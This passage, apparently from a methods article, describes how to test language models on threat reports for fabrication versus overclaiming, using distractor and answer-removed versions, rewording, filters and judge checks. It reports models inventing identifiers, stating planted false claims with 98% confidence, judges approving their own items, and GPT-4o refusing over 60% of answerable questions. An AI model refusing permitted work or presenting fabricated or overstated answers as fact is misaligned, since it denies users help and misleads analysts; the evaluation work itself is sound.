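| Answer removed | Nothing | No | Not identified |
| Answer removed, distractor left in | Nothing | Yes | Not identified |
| Evidence only suggestive | "Traces on the gateway resemble those of attacks through CVE-2025-5777." | Yes | Possibly CVE-2025-5777 |

Fabrication and overclaiming predict different answers in the last three versions.

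| Version | A model that mainly fabricates | A model that mainly overclaims |
|---|---|---|
| Answer present | Usually right, perhaps with invented details | Usually right |
| Answer removed | Names an identifier that exists nowhere | Usually abstains, because the report offers no candidate |
| Answer removed, distractor left in | Names an identifier that exists nowhere | States CVE-2023-3519 as fact |
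| Evidence only suggestive | May add invented evidence | States CVE-2025-5777 as fact |

An overconfident model might output 90% confidence in every version, even where few of its answers are right. A well-calibrated model would output a lower figure when the evidence is only suggestive.

If a model names a real Citrix flaw that the report never mentions, that answer needs its own label, such as "unsupported guess", because checking only the report would make the flaw look invented.

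### Why the distractor matters

Small models can abstain almost perfectly when the answer is missing but still fail to abstain when a plausible false answer takes its place. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters general-knowledge questions with five passages each, and instructed them to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. When the answer was missing, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. When one passage contained a planted false answer, they answered 41.6% on average, ranging from 13.6% to 74.3% across models and question sets.

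In one example, Setiawan replaced the singer Tami Lynn's name with "Anne Archer" in a passage about who sang a song. Across all the prompts and checks in the study, 59.6% of the answers to questions with a planted falsehood repeated it, and 4.3% gave the true answer. Setiawan calls the remaining 36.2% hallucinations, but did not check whether those answers came from the other four passages, so the figure is not a fabrication rate.

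The planted answers also make poor distractors for measuring overclaiming. The altered passage supports "Anne Archer", so a careful reader with only those passages might give the same answer. A better distractor is one a careful reader can rule out, such as CVE-2023-3519, which the Ostrell report ties to a different break-in and describes as patched.

The distractor should also be on topic. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), models correctly refused 95.0% of unanswerable questions when the remaining passages were random, but they refused less reliably when a search engine had chosen passages on a similar subject.

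The version with the answer present tests for the opposite mistake, refusing a question that can be answered. A model that always replied "not identified" would get a perfect score on both versions without an answer. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found a mild form of this behaviour in GPT-4o, which missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made but refused more than 60% of answerable questions.

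### Writing the suggestive version

Muhamed and colleagues also show how to vary the strength of evidence. They altered passages at three levels of severity. A competent model should still answer after the mildest changes, but refuse when the defects are clear or severe. However, the models could only answer or refuse, and suggestive evidence often calls for a hedged answer instead. Evaluators of the Ostrell report should count "possibly CVE-2025-5777" as correct. They should count both "CVE-2025-5777" and "not identified" as imperfect, the first because it overstates the evidence and the second because it leaves the evidence out.

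Whether a sentence is only suggestive is a matter of judgement, so several people can rate each candidate before the test. The evaluators can then keep only the sentences that most raters say support a possibility.

### Making sure the answer is gone

Deleting one sentence may leave the answer elsewhere in the report. For example, CVE-2025-5777 is also known as CitrixBleed 2, so a report that contains that nickname still identifies the flaw. The answer may also remain in a title, a table or the name of a linked file.

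In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) developed a way to check this before testing any model. They used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, in which solvers work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. For each example, they counted the questions that require a word found only in that example. In one puzzle, for instance, two questions require the Pali word "hoti" ("is"), which appears in only one example. Forty-six of the puzzles had at least one such example.

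They then deleted the most important example from each puzzle and gave the altered puzzles to three leading models. The models rarely abstained, although they were instructed to when information was missing, and they often still answered correctly. The models may have memorized the published puzzles or inferred the missing word from related forms. Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge that counting whole words cannot rule out such inferences.

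Evaluators need a separate category for correct answers to questions whose supporting passages they removed. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) calls these "gold leaks". It removed the passages for 400 questions in each of three collections and compared two search systems. On average, about 9% of the answers from one system and 11% from the other were gold leaks. Counting them as abstentions would make a model look more cautious than it is, and counting them as fabrications would be wrong because the answers are true.

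Asking a model the same questions without any report shows which answers it already knows. Setiawan's models answered 12.0% of the planted-answer test questions correctly from memory, and one model reached 32.7% on one set. Evaluators can exclude these questions or report them separately.

### Two models that abstain equally often

Suppose Model A and Model B each read 100 reports from which the evaluators have removed the answer but not the distractor. Each model abstains on 40 reports and answers on the other 60.

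| Response | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 40 | 40 |
| Names an identifier found nowhere | 54 | 5 |
| Names an identifier from the report | 6 | 55 |

A test that counted only abstentions would score the models equally, but 90% of Model A's wrong answers are fabrications, compared with 8% of Model B's. Looking up each identifier in the public catalogue would catch 54 of Model A's errors but only 5 of Model B's. Catching most of Model B's errors would require checking which incident the report connects with the identifier.

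The version without the distractor shows whether Model B invents identifiers when it has no real one to use. If it now abstains 92 times and invents 8 identifiers, its earlier errors depended mostly on the distractor. If it instead invents 50, the low fabrication count in the table was misleading, because the distractor hid a strong tendency to fabricate.

The table also does not show how firmly either model worded its answers. The evaluators can measure this with the suggestive version. If Model A writes "possibly" in 85 of 100 answers and Model B does so in only 20, Model B overclaims far more often. A different model could do badly on both tests.

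### Asking the same question in other words

A wrong answer to one wording does not show that a model cannot answer the question. Kim, Gal and colleagues (not the group that studied malicious scripts) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026). They had the models answer general-knowledge questions from memory, using up to 30 wordings and varying the instructions and settings.

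The researchers call an error a "semantic illusion" if any alternative wording produces the right answer. If none does, they call it a "confabulation", or put it in a third group if the model expresses uncertainty at least once. About ten wordings were enough for fairly stable results.

When no instruction invited the model to say "I don't know", 36% of the errors were confabulations and 2% were expressions of uncertainty. Adding one such instruction changed the shares to 4% and 32%. A single admission of doubt puts a question in the uncertain group, so the models may not have abstained most of the time. Still, a test that never offers the option to abstain cannot show whether a model would have used it.

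These groups do not replace a provenance check, because a confabulation in this sense might name a real person and a semantic illusion might name someone who does not exist. In the Ostrell test, rewording the question is most useful when the report contains the answer. If a model finds CVE-2025-5777 under one wording and misses it under another, it can evidently read the report, so the failure lies in how it handled the question.

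Counting answers that express uncertainty together with firmly stated errors can also make a detection method look better than it is. Kim, Gal and colleagues tested seven methods that use uncertainty to detect hallucinations. When the instructions invited "I don't know", these methods missed 50.4% of confabulations but only 30.8% of the answers that already included a warning of uncertainty.

### The residual error trap

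Removing one kind of error raises the share of every other kind, even if their numbers stay the same. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and makes 100 errors, of which 60 are fabrications and 40 are overclaims about real items. A filter then looks up every identifier in a public registry and deletes those that do not exist, which removes 55 of the fabrications. The share of errors that are overclaims rises from 40% to 89%, although there are still 40 of them.

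| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrications | 60 | 5 |
| Overclaims | 40 | 40 |
| All errors | 100 | 45 |
| Overclaims as a share of errors | 40% | 89% |
| Overclaims per 1,000 questions | 40 | 40 |

Overclaims make up 89% of the remaining errors, but the model does not overclaim any more than before. Most of its original errors were fabrications, so the figure does not show that overclaiming was its main problem.

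Suppose the software prompts the model again whenever the filter rejects an identifier. In 25 of the 55 cases, the model replaces the invented identifier with a real one from the wrong incident, and in the other 30 it abstains. There are now 65 overclaims and 5 fabrications, so overclaims make up 93% of the errors. That share is close to the 89% in the table, but this time the number of overclaims has risen by more than half, a difference that shows up only in the rate per question.

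Evaluators should divide the number of errors by the number of questions or reports, because the filter changes the number of claims. They should also publish the error counts from before the filter so that readers can tell what it removed.

The same caution applies to the repairs that Kim and colleagues made to Qwen3-8B for reading malicious scripts. Distorted or misjudged strings made up a larger share of the model's errors afterwards, but their number may not have risen.

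### Equal accuracy, different errors

Models with almost the same error rate can differ in how serious their errors are. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) compared 21 open-weight models on 10,000 general-knowledge questions. Other language models scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (largely invented). Llama 3.1 8B made errors in 60.7% of its answers and Qwen3-Next-80B in 59.2%, but Wang's figures imply 9,750 major errors (scores of 3 or higher) per million questions for Llama and 3,252 for Qwen.

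Wang's main measure is a slope that describes how quickly errors become rarer as they become more severe. When scores were based on human ratings, 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different slopes. With scores from language models alone, 31 pairs did.

The slope can be misleading about the worst errors. Wang's leading example compares DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which both had an error rate of 58.6%. DeepSeek's slope suggests a greater tendency towards severe errors, but the estimated number of major errors per million questions is almost the same for both models, at 4,261 for DeepSeek and 4,260 for Ministral. A direct count is easier to interpret, and it still supports the general finding, because 58 pairs with similar error rates differed significantly in how many major errors they made.

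The types of error also varied with severity. Three people classified the errors in a sample of 519 answers. Of the mildest errors, 71% were facts the model recalled wrongly and none were fabrications. Of the errors scored between 2 and 4, 39% were fabrications. This is partly because the scale reserves its highest scores for invented content.

Wang concludes that larger models shift towards fabrication, which made up 29.2% of the classified errors from models with at least 24 billion parameters. Because this is a share of errors, it does not show that larger models fabricate more often. Gemma 3 4B had a higher estimated rate of major errors than Gemma 3 27B (62,742 versus 5,801 per million questions), but not all major errors are fabrications. The scoring was also less reliable for small models because the second judge often returned no score. For Phi-3.5-mini, only 95 of 4,000 answers had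 scores from two judges. The effect of size on fabrication therefore remains uncertain.

### Adding one false sentence

Qian tested whether a model's confidence in a claim depends on whether the claim is true or only on whether the text states it. Qian added one sentence, written in the style of the original, to each of 45 threat reports and gave the altered reports to DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. In some versions, the added sentence falsely connected a vulnerability or an organisation with the incident.

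The models usually accepted the false statement. DeepSeek connected the added vulnerability with the incident in 95.6% of cases and GLM in 100%. For the added organisation, the figures were 73.3% and 95.6%. Neither stated confidence nor repetition across runs separated false items from true ones. DeepSeek's average stated confidence in the fake items was 98%, and both models repeated them in about 89% of runs.

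The task is to extract a report's claims, so a model that accepts a plain statement in the report has not necessarily misread it. The models did not fabricate these items either, since they came from the report. High confidence in such an answer can only mean that the text supports it, and an analyst needs a separate source to check whether the text is true. Looking up the identifier would reveal that a vulnerability does not exist, but not that an accusation against a real organisation is false.

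Another version is better evidence of misreading. The sentence added to the report explicitly described a fake vulnerability as unrelated to the incident. DeepSeek still connected the two in 26.7% of cases, and GLM in 4.5%. The average stated confidence in these wrong answers was 98%.

When the added sentence withdrew a vulnerability that the report had correctly linked to the incident, GLM dropped the vulnerability in 76.2% of cases and DeepSeek in only 34.1%. GLM was therefore more likely than DeepSeek to accept a false statement, but also more likely to follow a sentence that limited or withdrew one. A single score for resistance to false sentences would hide that difference. Qian did not run these tests on the flagship model or on any model that meets this report's definition of small.

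### When the test software causes the errors

Test software can affect scores more than the choice of model does. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) examined eight security tests with 10 models and found 15 recurring faults, some of which changed a model's score by more than 80 percentage points.

Unreadable answers cause some of the largest distortions in reported scores. On a task that matches vulnerabilities to underlying weaknesses, the scoring program could read only 2 of Gemma-4-31B's 1,000 answers. Both were correct, and the program ignored the rest, so the reported score was 100%. Counting the unreadable answers as wrong gives 0.2%. When Berriche and colleagues ran the task again with consistent settings, Gemma scored 70.9%.

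Unreadable answers should be reported separately because they are neither abstentions nor fabrications. In the tests on malicious scripts, 13.7% of Qwen3-8B's outputs were unusable. Kim and colleagues counted them as empty lists, which lowers recall but cannot add false positives. This can make a model that often fails to finish look less prone to fabrication than it is.

Other evaluation faults make a capable model appear to lack knowledge. One test stopped each model at its first line break, which cut off Qwen3.6-35B before it had finished reasoning and lowered its score by 85.9 percentage points. Primus-Merged, a security model with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.3% on the same test when its whole output had to match the answer, and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. Evaluators should save the raw outputs so that they can apply a different scoring rule without running the model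 again.

Consistent settings also changed the rankings, moving nine of the 10 models by at least three places on at least one test. Berriche and colleagues do not present their settings as the only correct ones. For example, their software uses a language model to read the answers, and other reasonable choices would give different scores.

### Examples in the prompt

Sample values can create errors that look like fabrications. One of the security tests included a placeholder to show the answer format, and 4 of the 10 models handled it badly. Gemma-4-31B copied the placeholder, while two other models mostly returned nothing. All four gave valid answers once Berriche and colleagues removed the placeholder.

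Evaluators can detect copying by putting one sample value, such as sample-one.example, in half the prompts and another, such as sample-two.example, in the other half. If a model's wrong answers change to match the sample value, it is copying from the prompt. If it gives the same address with both prompts, the address must come from somewhere else. This test could settle whether the private address that appeared 206 times in the study by Morales and colleagues was copied from the instructions.

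### Labels and judges

When reference answers cover only part of what a question asks for, correct answers can look like overclaims. Reference answers should therefore be complete, and mark which items belong to the incident and which are background. Otherwise, evaluators can't tell whether an unmatched item is a background mention or a correct answer missing from the reference.

Disagreement between models can help find wrong labels but cannot show how common they are. Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the reference answer. An automated checker examined 998 of them and found that 238 had a wrong label, while 653 were false alarms. The 23.8% rate of wrong labels applies only to these flagged questions, not to the tests as a whole.

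Language models that judge answers sometimes treat caution as error. Wang examined 340 answers that such judges had scored as moderate errors and found that 33.5% deserved a much lower score or were correct. Correct answers surrounded by caveats were a common case. In a test of overclaiming, such a judge would wrongly penalise careful wording.

Model judges can also favour their own work. Muhamed and colleagues had four models write test questions and check one another's. On average, the models approved 91.0% of their own questions and 82.1% of the others'. Agreement between some pairs of models was close to chance, with a kappa as low as 0.061. The researchers kept only questions that all four models approved, and a human expert then accepted 93.1% of a sample from the single-document test.

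Agreement between annotators also needs checking separately for each label, because a high percentage of agreement can be meaningless when one label is rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 5 of 100 claims as fabricated, but never the same ones. They agree on the other 90 claims, yet their kappa is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Both would report a fabrication rate of 5%, which would look reliable even though they had not agreed on a single fabricated claim. Publishing kappa with and without borderline cases, as Qian did, shows how much the result depends on the hardest judgements.

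### Remembered reports and small samples

A model may have seen a public report during training, so it can give the answer even after the evaluators remove it. Reports published after training avoid this problem. In the script study, Kim and colleagues collected the 251 newer scripts after the stated knowledge cutoff of every model except GPT-5.6-terra. Qwen3-8B had an F1 score of 41.6 on the recent JavaScript files and 24.7 on the older public ones. Memorisation would be expected to produce a higher score on the older files, although the two sets also differ in difficulty.

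Invented incidents avoid memorisation too, but they may be tidier than real reports. Evaluators could use both and check whether the models make the same kinds of error on each.

Rates measured on small samples can be far from the true rates. The 26.7% in Qian's test is 12 of 45 cases, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 16% and 41%. If one model fabricates on 40 of 100 items and another on 30 of a different 100, the margin of error on the 10-point difference is about 13 points, so their true rates might not differ. A model that fabricates nothing in 100 items could still have a true rate of about 3%.

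Claims from the same report are not independent evidence. If a model misreads one report and lists 15 wrong vulnerabilities, all 15 errors may come from one mistake in judgement. Evaluators should therefore calculate uncertainty by resampling whole reports, keeping all the claims and all four versions of each report together.
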